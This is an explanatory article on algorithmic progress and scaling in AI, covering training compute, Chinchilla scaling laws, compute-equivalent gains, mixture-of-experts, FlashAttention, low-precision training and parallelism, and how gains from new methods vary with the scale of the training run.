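# Algorithmic progress and scaling in AI: how better methods and more compute combine

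## What algorithmic progress means and how it is compared with compute

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is any change in methods or data that lets a developer reach a given capability with less computing power. Examples include better network designs, better training procedures and cleaner training text. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Anson Ho (2026) prefers the term "software progress" because much of the gain may come from data.

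The other main source of improvement is scale, which means training larger models on more text with more chips. New methods and larger training runs have tended to arrive together, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) list as one limitation of their estimates in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. To compare methods with scale, researchers express both as amounts of training computation.

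### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. The network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication.

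The usual shortcut for counting them comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the network multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, at about twice that cost. The total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

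$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, $N$ counts only the active parameters. When a developer publishes too little for this calculation, Epoch AI's *Estimation* offers a second method, which is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that peak they reach in practice, typically 30–50%.

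More compute lowers a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. Formally, loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2 (in natural-log units) corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and described the results with one formula, a scaling law:

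$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, and $E$ is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having finite training data. $A$ and $B$ scale these two terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly each shrinks as $N$ or $D$ grows. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original constants came from a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 data points from a published figure and obtained $E = 1.817$, $A = 482$, $\alpha = 0.348$, $B = 2085$ and $\beta = 0.366$.

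DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 2.000, of which 0.050 comes from limited size and 0.132 from limited data. Chinchilla used about the same compute, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.974, with 0.081 from limited size and 0.075 from limited data. Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Under the corrected fit, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, and it hardly changes with the compute budget because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal.

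The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. If a developer keeps model size and data in balance, a tenfold increase in compute removes only about a third of the loss above $E$.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Chinchilla beat Gopher by dividing the same compute budget better between model size and training data, so the difference counts as algorithmic progress. The compute-equivalent gain measures such an improvement as the factor by which a developer could cut training compute with the new method and still match the old method's performance. Under the corrected formula, a model with Chinchilla's proportions would reach Gopher's loss with roughly half of Gopher's compute, a gain of about 2. Ho and colleagues calculate a gain of 2 to 4 from this change at the scale of large recent models.

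To measure the gain from a new method, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compare a model's performance with and without the method at the same compute $C$. They then estimate the compute $C'$ that the old method would need to reach the higher performance. The gain is $C'/C$, so if the old method needs 5 times the compute, the gain is 5.

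Both procedures measure a horizontal distance on the same graph, which has training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. Each method has a rising curve, and a better method's curve lies further to the left. The horizontal distance between two curves shows how much less compute the better method needs to reach the same capability, and the vertical distance shows how much more capability it achieves with the same compute. Effective compute is the compute the older method would have needed to match the better method's result. It equals the actual training compute multiplied by the factor by which the better method reduces the compute needed.

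A gain can therefore be measured only against a specified older method, called the reference algorithm. The gain can also vary with the size of the training run, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a function of compute, $f(C)$, rather than a single number. A single number holds for every amount of compute only when the two methods' scaling curves are parallel.

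The measured gain also depends on the test, especially for post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, developers adapt it to tasks using worked examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Davidson and colleagues examined InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions. They estimated a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction following and none on many other language tests, so the first figure does not mean that the model improved 3,900-fold overall. Extra pre-training tends to help across domains, while many post-training gains are limited to one.

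### Shares of progress

Suppose a new model uses 4 times the training compute of its predecessor, and better methods make each FLOP 3 times as productive. Effective compute has grown 12-fold. How much of that growth came from compute?

Plain subtraction does not settle it. More compute alone would have taken the total from 1 to 4, a rise of 3, and better methods alone would have taken it from 1 to 3, a rise of 2. The actual rise is 11, so more than half of it exists only because the two changes came together. Logarithms avoid the difficulty by turning the product into a sum:

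$$\ln 12 = \ln 4 + \ln 3, \qquad 2.48 \approx 1.39 + 1.10$$

Compute accounts for 1.39 of the 2.48, or 56%, and algorithms account for the other 44%. When researchers give the "relative contribution" of algorithms to effective compute, they mean a share of logarithms calculated this way.

Algorithms' share of a gain in capability depends on whether compute or methods are counted first, so it can differ from their share of the growth in effective compute. On the corrected scaling law, 4 times the compute removes about 22% of the loss above $E$, and 12 times the effective compute removes about 36%. If compute is counted first, it accounts for 22 of the 36 points, but if methods are counted first, each factor accounts for 18. Ho and colleagues average over the possible orders, a technique from game theory called the Shapley value. They apply it to perplexity, a transformed version of loss, and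 the result depends heavily on which models they compare. Algorithms account for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM (both older designs that read text one token at a time), but about 7% of the improvement from an early 2018 transformer (the design that now dominates) to GPT-3.

The algorithmic share can also fall while algorithms improve at a steady rate, because it depends on how fast compute grows. If efficiency still triples, as in the example, but compute grows only 1.5 times because chips are scarce, the algorithmic share rises from 44% to 73%. Ho and colleagues favour the explanation that their own estimated shares declined because investment in compute sped up while algorithms kept improving at a steady rate.

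### Chips, budgets and the cost of running a model

Growth in effective compute has three factors: how much more a developer spends, how many more FLOP each dollar buys, and how much more efficiently algorithms use each FLOP. The fourfold increase in compute above might come from a doubled budget and chips that deliver twice as many FLOP per dollar, whereas the factor of 3 is algorithmic progress.

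Faster hardware and better methods can both shorten a training run, but faster hardware doesn't change the number of FLOP the run needs. At the peak speeds given in *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, Nvidia's H100 chip does as much computation in one hour as the older V100 does in 7.9 hours. The FLOP count also stays the same when engineers raise the fraction of peak speed that their chips reach from 30% to 50%. Some software improvements have the same effect. Gundlach and colleagues point to FlashAttention, a technique that saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count. A measure based on training FLOP doesn't capture any of these savings.

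The measure also leaves out inference efficiency, or how much compute it takes to run a finished model. Improving inference efficiency can make training less efficient. Under the corrected scaling law, a model half Chinchilla's size could match its loss if trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take about 30% more compute than Chinchilla's, but running the model would take about half as much. Developers make this trade deliberately, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Such a model is less efficient to train by the definition used here, but it may be the better product for a company with many users.

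### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has, as methods improve over time. Frontier progress is the efficiency gain that better methods offer a developer trying to go beyond every existing model.

If every innovation shifted the whole curve by the same factor, the two rates would be equal. Distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, shows why they can differ. A developer who distils an existing model may need far less compute than its creator did, which looks like a large efficiency gain. But as Ho points out in an essay for Epoch AI, someone whose largest training run used $10^{25}$ FLOP cannot use distillation to beat their own best model at that same budget, because they have no better model to copy. Catch-up also usually takes place at smaller training scales, where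 an innovation may save more or less compute than it does in the largest runs.

Catch-up is also far easier to observe. Researchers can pick a level of capability and find the model that reached it with the least compute each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this, and also tracks how the capability achieved with a fixed amount of compute changes over time. The second measure is closer to what frontier developers care about, though at modest amounts of compute it can still include help from larger models. To measure frontier progress directly, a developer would have to train a new flagship model twice at the same enormous scale, once with current methods and once with old ones, and no developer has an obvious reason to pay for the run with old methods.

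### Substitute for scale, or a reason for more of it

One interpretation is that better methods can substitute for scale. A developer with fewer chips can make up the difference by improving its methods, so hardware limits constrain capability only loosely. Davidson and colleagues provide some support for this view. They found that fine-tuning, a small additional round of training, typically cost less than 1% of the original run, so people who could not afford to train a leading model might still improve one considerably.

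On the second reading, better methods raise the value of scale because each FLOP accomplishes more, and some methods may help only in large runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates those methods from ones that help at any size. Ho and colleagues suggest that the transformer may have mattered partly as a way to use compute productively, in which case some of the gains they attribute to scale should be credited to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with the most compute have gained the most from new algorithms.

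A parallel shift of the curve fits both readings equally well. It reduces the compute needed for old capabilities and makes new ones reachable, but it doesn't change the benefit of the next doubling of compute. The dispute is about whether new methods make the curve steeper, what developers do with the compute they save, and whether researchers can find and test new methods without ever larger experiments.

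No single kind of evidence answers all of that. Theory can show what follows if compute and research combine in a certain way, but estimating the strength of the connection requires data. Statistical studies of published models cover the whole field over many years, including gains from better data, which Ho and colleagues cannot separate from gains from better algorithms. The inputs to these studies are often rough. Epoch AI classes its compute figure for GPT-4 as "speculative", which means the 90% interval extends by a factor of about 31 in either direction. The studies also cover only models that developers chose to build, so they cannot show what GPT-4's methods would have achieved with ten times the compute.

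In a controlled experiment, a researcher changes one component, holds the rest fixed and measures the gain. This is the closest thing to proof of cause in this field, but the models tested are small. The transformers in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla, so any conclusion about large models rests on extrapolation.

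Prices show how fast a given capability becomes cheaper to use, but they depend on inference efficiency, hardware costs and profit margins as well as training methods. AI companies know their own training compute and could resolve much of this uncertainty, but they publish selectively and sometimes with little detail. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once gave an "informal estimate" of the yearly rate of post-training progress without explaining its reasoning, according to Ho's essay.

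## How innovations make larger training runs possible

A developer who wants to train a larger model may be unable to afford the extra FLOP, may lose time while chips wait for data, or may see the run fail. Some innovations let a model reach the same loss with fewer FLOP, and some get more useful FLOP per second out of the same chip. Others let a run finish by keeping it stable or within the chips' memory.

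### Fewer FLOP for the same loss: from LSTMs to transformers

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the leading recurrent design before the transformer. With each token it reads, it updates a running summary of fixed size. Learned gates set how much of the old summary to keep and how much to add from the new token. In outline, the summary after token $t$ is

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the new token. The summary after token 1,000 needs the summary after token 999, so training on a 1,000-token passage takes 1,000 steps in strict order. A chip can work on many passages side by side, but each step is still a fairly small calculation, and chips reach full speed only on large ones. The signal that corrects the parameters also has to travel back through those steps, and developers usually cut it short. In the LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues trained, it went back only 32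 tokens.

A transformer has no running summary. It connects each position directly to all earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. For each position the network computes three lists of numbers: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output at position $t$ is a weighted average of the values up to that point:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} w_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad w_{ts} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

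The weights add up to 1, and $d$ is the number of entries in the query. A close match between $q_t$ and $k_s$ gives position $s$ a large weight. Within a layer, the output at one position doesn't depend on the output at the position before it. Since the whole passage is available during training, a chip can compute every position at once in a few large matrix multiplications. A 60-layer transformer still computes its layers in order, but this takes 60 stages regardless of the passage's length. The drawback is that the number of query-key pairs grows with the square of the passage's length.

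Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model with the same basic framework, took about 80,000 times as much compute and ran on 2,048 chips. Controlled experiments have found that transformers also reach a given loss with fewer FLOP than LSTMs. However, transformers still generate text sequentially, which slows reinforcement learning, another use for compute, because the model has to write out its attempts.

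### Mixture of experts

Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward block, a set of large matrices that processes each position separately. These blocks hold most of the parameters. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, so a model with more capacity also needs more compute per token.

A mixture-of-experts model weakens that connection. It replaces the feed-forward block with a router and many smaller blocks called experts. The router is a small learned component that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up those experts' outputs, weighted by score.

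DeepSeek-V3 has 256 such experts in most of its layers, and the router picks 8 for each token. One further expert processes every token. The model has 671 billion parameters in total and uses 37 billion per token, according to DeepSeek-AI (2024), in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. At 6 FLOP per active parameter, the training cost per token is:

$$\text{DeepSeek-V3: } 6 \times 37 \times 10^9 \approx 2.2 \times 10^{11} \text{ FLOP}$$

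$$\text{Dense model of the same total size: } 6 \times 671 \times 10^9 \approx 4.0 \times 10^{12} \text{ FLOP}$$

Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took roughly $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A dense model with the same total number of parameters would have needed about 18 times as much, or $6.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

This design can fail if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, because the others then learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Earlier developers added a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek-AI relied mainly on an adjustable bonus added to each expert's score when routing. After every training step, the bonus falls slightly for overloaded experts and rises for underused ones.

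The compute-equivalent gain reported in the literature is only about 2 because it compares two training runs that reach the same loss, whereas the factor of 18 compares two models of the same total size. A dense model with 671 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would probably be better than DeepSeek-V3, so a smaller dense model would be enough to match it. The gain depends on how much smaller that model can be.

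Extra parameters that sit unused on most tokens improve performance, but the returns are weak. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) treats parameter count and compute as separate ways to improve performance. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, reads one of the paper's charts in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* as showing that a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters did as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion. Multiplying the number of experts by 64 therefore cut compute per token by a factor of about 3.5 for the same performance.

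Gundlach and colleagues reviewed five studies and estimated a gain of at most 2x. One study found slightly less than 2x, and another found substantially less at equal compute. A third reported a larger gain but did not control for compute.

One of the five, *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025), compared dense and mixture-of-experts models with about 2 billion total parameters. The best mixture used about 20% of its parameters on each token. Its error was 0.0064 bits per character lower than a dense model's with the same training compute, and 0.0049 higher than a dense model's with 1.8 times the compute. Interpolating between the two dense models on a logarithmic scale gives a compute gain of about 1.4 times. The result was stronger at 7 billion parameters, where the mixture beat a dense model with 1.9 times its compute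 in every benchmark category.

Li and colleagues gave both designs the same total number of parameters because a finished model has to fit in memory. This made the test demanding for mixture-of-experts models, since a developer who cares only about training compute can add experts until memory runs out.

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed the mixture to be larger and found a much bigger gain. They fitted a formula to more than 300 training runs, and it predicted a more than sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP for a design that activates about 3% of its experts. They then trained a mixture with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.855 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same 1 trillion tokens. The mixture reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

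That confirmation comes from one pair of models, trained by the company that was developing the design. But it is a direct comparison, and the mixture activated a far smaller share of its parameters than the best one in Li and colleagues' tests. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate covers innovations up to 2023 and leaves out the newer methods for scaling the number of experts. A gain of 2 is reasonable for that period but probably too low for the best recent designs.

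With a gain of 2, DeepSeek-V3 would match a dense model with about 74 billion parameters trained on the same text. A gain of 7 would raise that to about 260 billion, well below DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion.

### More useful FLOP per second from the same chip

A chip can multiply numbers far faster than it can fetch them from its main memory. Pope estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that most graphics processors (GPUs), the chips developers use for training, can do around 300 multiplications for each number they fetch. A calculation that uses each number only a few times leaves most of the chip idle.

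For a passage of 32,768 tokens, a single attention calculation produces a table of about 1.1 billion query-key scores, taking up about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per score. A layer performs many of these calculations in parallel. The standard program used to write the whole table to main memory, read it back to turn the scores into weights, and then read it again to average the values.

FlashAttention never writes out the full table of attention scores. It divides the queries, keys and values into tiles small enough for the fast memory next to the arithmetic units, then processes one tile at a time, keeping a running total that lets it correct earlier partial results as new scores come in. The output is the same as that of standard attention, apart from rounding. When the training signal travels back through the network, FlashAttention recalculates the scores instead of storing them, so it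 performs slightly more FLOP than standard attention but still finishes sooner. The memory it needs grows in proportion to the length of the passage rather than to its square, which makes training on long texts much more practical.

Low-precision arithmetic speeds up multiplication. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers. Moving to 8 bits in theory doubles the speed of a matrix multiplication and halves the memory each number takes up. But an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so a program has to rescale each group of numbers to make the largest one fit. A single outlier can then squeeze the other numbers into the few values nearest zero.

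DeepSeek-AI dealt with this by rescaling values in small groups, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its own group. Each group of 128 consecutive intermediate values has its own scale, as does each 128-by-128 block of parameters. The hardware caused a second problem, because the chips kept only about 14 bits of precision while adding up products of 8-bit numbers. In one test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's program therefore moves the partial sum into a 32-bit register after every 128 terms. It also keeps the most sensitive parts of the network, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

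In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about 1 trillion tokens, the loss from 8-bit training stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training, which DeepSeek-AI considers within the normal randomness of training. Even if the difference were real, the corrected scaling law implies that only about 19% more compute would offset a 0.25% gap at Chinchilla's scale, while the 8-bit multiplications run at up to twice the speed.

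DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 2.66 million GPU-hours. Dividing the FLOP used in pre-training by that time gives about 340 trillion useful FLOP per second per chip, roughly 35% of the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

### Larger runs that would otherwise fail

A large model does not fit on one chip. Even at one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's parameters would fill 671 gigabytes, and each of the Nvidia H800 chips used to train it holds 80. Training also needs memory for the gradients (the corrections to each parameter) and for the values that the optimizer, which applies these corrections, stores for each parameter.

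OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks* briefly defines several ways to divide the work among chips. In data parallelism, each chip holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch, which is the text the model reads between updates. The chips then average their gradients. This speeds up training but doesn't help when the model is too large to fit on one chip. A refinement called ZeRO saves memory by dividing the optimizer's records among the chips.

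Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication across several chips. It reduces the memory each chip needs, but the chips have to exchange partial results inside every layer, so it works well only over very fast connections.

Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different chips, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line. If the whole batch moved through at once, all but one station would be waiting at any moment. Developers therefore cut the batch into smaller pieces that follow one another. With $p$ stations and $m$ pieces, a simple schedule leaves each station idle for this fraction of the time:

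$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a pipeline of 16 stages. Sending each batch through whole would leave the stages idle 94% of the time, and splitting it into 64 pieces would reduce that to 19%. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Pope calls pipelining "a massive hassle" and points out that pipelining saves memory rather than time when running a finished model.

A mixture of experts adds expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips. Each token then has to travel to its experts and back at every layer. DeepSeek-AI found that this communication took about as long as the computation, so chips doing one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting. Its engineers limited each token to experts on at most four of the cluster's eight-chip machines. They also wrote a pipeline schedule in which the chips work on one piece of the batch while the data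 for another is in transit. They saved enough memory elsewhere to avoid tensor parallelism.

A model that fits in memory may still fail to learn. In a plain deep network, the training signal passes backwards through every layer, and each layer multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, only 0.2% of the signal is left after 60 layers, so the early layers barely learn. If it is 1.1, the signal grows about 300-fold and the updates become unstable.

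A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the input to layer $l$, and $F$ is the calculation the layer performs. The layer only has to learn a correction to its input, and the training signal can pass directly back through the addition. Normalization also helps by rescaling the numbers inside the network to a standard size, so they don't grow or shrink as they pass through many layers.

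The placement of normalization also matters. The original transformer normalized after the addition, which interrupts the direct route at every layer. Most later models normalize only the input to $F$ and leave the direct route clear. In a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, Gundlach and colleagues measured an 87% gain in training efficiency from this change. Switching to a simpler normalization formula gained 9%.

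Large runs also depend on settings that training does not adjust, such as the batch size and the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each update. A rate that is too high can make training diverge, and one that is too low wastes compute. On a small model a developer can try dozens of combinations, but nobody can afford to repeat a flagship run dozens of times. Tian and colleagues searched for the best settings in runs of $3 \times 10^{17}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP and fitted rules for mixture-of-experts models:

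$$\text{learning rate} = 1.1576\, C^{-0.1529}, \qquad \text{batch size} = 0.0694\, C^{0.3644}$$

For 100 times more compute, the rules halve the learning rate and make the batch about 5.4 times larger. Tian and colleagues tested the rules by fitting them on runs of up to $10^{20}$ FLOP and predicting good settings for three times that compute. The predictions held for models that activated between 4.7% and 10.9% of their experts.

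Researchers disagree about how general such rules are. Tian and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models need larger batches than dense models at high compute, whereas Li and colleagues applied one set of rules to both. Another approach, maximal update parametrization, changes how each layer's initial parameters and learning rate depend on the network's width, so that the best learning rate for a narrow network stays close to the best for a wide one.

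These methods protect the large investment in a training run. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used 2,048 chips for nearly two months. In a run that long, a sudden jump in loss can force the developer to return to an earlier saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since. DeepSeek-AI reports that it never had to do this during the DeepSeek-V3 run.

### What a count of FLOP misses

FlashAttention does not reduce the FLOP count, so its benefit is easily mistaken for the effect of more compute. If FlashAttention and similar engineering raise a chip's useful speed from 30% to 45% of its peak, a developer with a fixed stock of chips can put 1.5 times as many FLOP into a run of the same length. A study that separates compute from algorithms will count the difference as growth in compute, although it came from better software. The same happens on a larger scale with parallelism, without which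 no developer could combine thousands of chips in one run. Barnett catalogued 36 such innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, nine of which took negligible FLOP to develop. These nine include faster ways to compute a mathematically identical result, which need no long training run to confirm that the model still learns.

Mixture of experts leads to the opposite error. *Efficient Mixture of Experts Models*, a set of course slides from Brown University, explains that each expert receives only a fraction of the batch, so a chip does less arithmetic for each parameter it fetches. Slower processing therefore offsets part of the saving in FLOP. Li and colleagues allowed for this by including a dense model with nearly double the compute in their comparison.

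The compute-equivalent gain barely captures improvements in stability, because it assumes that the older method would reach the same performance with enough compute. If the older method's run diverges or stops improving, no amount of compute is enough and the gain is undefined. Researchers can measure it only where both methods work, which is where stability matters least. At a batch size of 64, Gundlach and colleagues found that AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, was 1.67 times as efficient as the older method of stochastic gradient descent. But they found it "nearly impossible" to scale up a transformer with stochastic gradient descent once the batch size exceeded 128, and data parallelism across many chips depends on large batches.

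## How the gain from an innovation can depend on scale

When a new method's scaling curve is steeper than the old one's, the compute-equivalent gain depends on the size of the training run, so a small laboratory and a large one benefit by different amounts from the same idea.

### Deriving the gain

Suppose a developer divides every compute budget well between model size and data. Loss then depends on compute alone, and researchers usually describe each method's curve with a power law:

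$$L_{\text{old}}(C) = E + aC^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{new}}(C) = E + bC^{-\beta}$$

The irreducible loss $E$ is assumed here to be the same for both methods. The rest is reducible loss. The constants $a$ and $b$ set its size, and the exponents set how quickly it falls as compute grows. (Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are exponents on compute. In the Chinchilla formula the same letters stood for the exponents on parameters and data.)

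To match an old model trained with compute $C$, the new method needs $C/f(C)$, where $f(C)$ is the gain. At that budget the two reducible losses are equal:

$$aC^{-\alpha} = b\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Solving for the smaller budget gives $C/f(C) = (b/a)^{1/\beta}\, C^{\alpha/\beta}$, and dividing $C$ by that gives the gain:

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

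If the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, $C$ drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the gain grows with compute. If $\beta$ is smaller, the gain shrinks, and an idea that helped in small runs can make large ones worse.

In an invented case with $\alpha = 0.08$ and $\beta = 0.10$, the power of $C$ is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, so every thousandfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by $1000^{0.2}$, or about 4. If the two curves cross at $10^{18}$ FLOP, where the gain is 1, then the gain is 4 at $10^{21}$ FLOP, 16 at $10^{24}$ and 63 at $10^{27}$. At $10^{15}$ it is 0.25, which means the new method needs four times as much compute as the old one. A researcher who could only do small runs would probably discard the new method. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that limits on compute could make such methods harder to discover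 as well as less useful.

The result is sensitive to small errors in the exponents. If $\beta$ were 0.09 instead of 0.10, a thousandfold rise in compute would multiply the gain by 2.2 rather than 4.

For the same pair of curves, the exponent also depends on which method's compute is used to express the gain. In the formula, $C$ is the old method's compute, but a developer usually knows the new model's compute. In terms of the new model's compute, the exponent is $\beta/\alpha - 1 = 0.25$, and a thousandfold increase multiplies the gain by 5.6.

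The same question arises when researchers measure capability with benchmarks instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models capability as a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and its main estimates assume that better methods raise the line without making it steeper. An appendix considers a change in slope but leaves measuring it to future work.

### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

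One well-documented gain that grows with scale came from a correction to a rule of thumb. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model and relatively little on more text:

$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should both grow in proportion to $C^{0.50}$, where $C$ is compute. For a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model 155 times larger and the training text 6.5 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, known as the Chinchilla rule, increases each about 32 times. Kaplan's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, and most of the large models that Hoffmann and colleagues listed were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

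Part of the error came from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula for how many parameters this leaves out:

$$N_{\text{total}} = N_{\text{other}} + 47{,}491\, N_{\text{other}}^{1/3}$$

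By this formula, embeddings make up half of a model with 10 million other parameters but only about 0.2% of one with 100 billion. When the other parameters grow tenfold, from 1 million to 10 million, the total grows only 3.5-fold. Leaving out the embeddings therefore makes the best model size appear to rise faster with compute than it does. Pearce and Song simulated training curves from the corrected Chinchilla formula at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used. When they left out the embeddings, they got an exponent of 0.78 instead of about 0.5. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings.

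In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the original experiment and corrected it step by step, using more than 900 training runs and two datasets. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had first measured, which Kaplan's team then adjusted to 0.73 to allow for batch size.

| Training setup | Model-size exponent, OpenWebText2 | Model-size exponent, RefinedWeb |
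|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| With the last layer's compute counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| With a shorter warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| With learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| With optimizer settings tuned by size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models, this was at least as long as the best training run, so they needed extra text just to get past it. This made small models appear to need a lot of data, so the data requirement seemed to grow slowly with scale. The table shows that the schedule on which the learning rate later decays, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, made little difference.

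Switching to the better rule produces a gain that grows with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues worked out how. They took the original Chinchilla formula as the truth, with exponents of 0.34 on parameters and 0.28 on data, and calculated the loss of a developer who followed Kaplan's rule:

$$L - E = \frac{28{,}738}{C^{0.248}} + \frac{20.3}{C^{0.076}}$$

The first term is the loss from limited model size, with an exponent of $0.73 \times 0.34$. The second is the loss from limited data, with an exponent of $0.27 \times 0.28$. Under the Chinchilla rule, the two losses together follow a single power law with an exponent of about 0.154. Under Kaplan's rule, the loss from limited model size falls faster than that, and the loss from limited data falls much more slowly.

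A sum of two different powers is not a power law, so the gain doesn't follow the formula for $f(C)$ derived above. Using the closed form from Gundlach and colleagues, the gain is about 1.5 at $10^{17}$ FLOP, 1.0 at $10^{19}$, 1.8 at $10^{21}$ and 7 at $10^{23}$. It varies even though the transformer's loss depends on parameters and data in the same way at every scale. Around $10^{19}$ FLOP the two rules give almost the same model, and above that Kaplan's rule trains the model on increasingly too little text. The comparison reduces to a difference between exponents of 0.076 and 0.154 only at enormous scale, once the shortage of data accounts for nearly all of the reducible loss.

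These figures probably overstate what developers gained in practice. At Gopher's budget, the closed form gives a gain of 14, but this assumes Kaplan's rule, which would have called for a model of about 800 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. The real Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which is closer to Chinchilla's proportions, so switching to them would have given a gain of about 4 with the same constants. The corrected Chinchilla fit lowers the two gains to about 7 and 2. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers were following.

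### One series of models, several rates of progress

A gain that grows with compute also grows with time for as long as developers keep enlarging their training runs. If a developer adopted the new method from the invented example, never improved it, and quadrupled compute every year, the gain over the old method would rise by a factor of $4^{0.25}$, or 41% a year. In the share calculation based on logarithms, algorithms would account for 20% of the growth in effective compute, although the algorithm had stayed the same. If compute grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, measured algorithmic progress would fall to 11% a year without any change in research.

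Gundlach and colleagues use mixture-of-experts transformers trained on steadily increasing amounts of compute to show that growth in compute-equivalent gain depends on the baseline. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the same models' gain over dense transformers stays at a factor of 2 over the same years.

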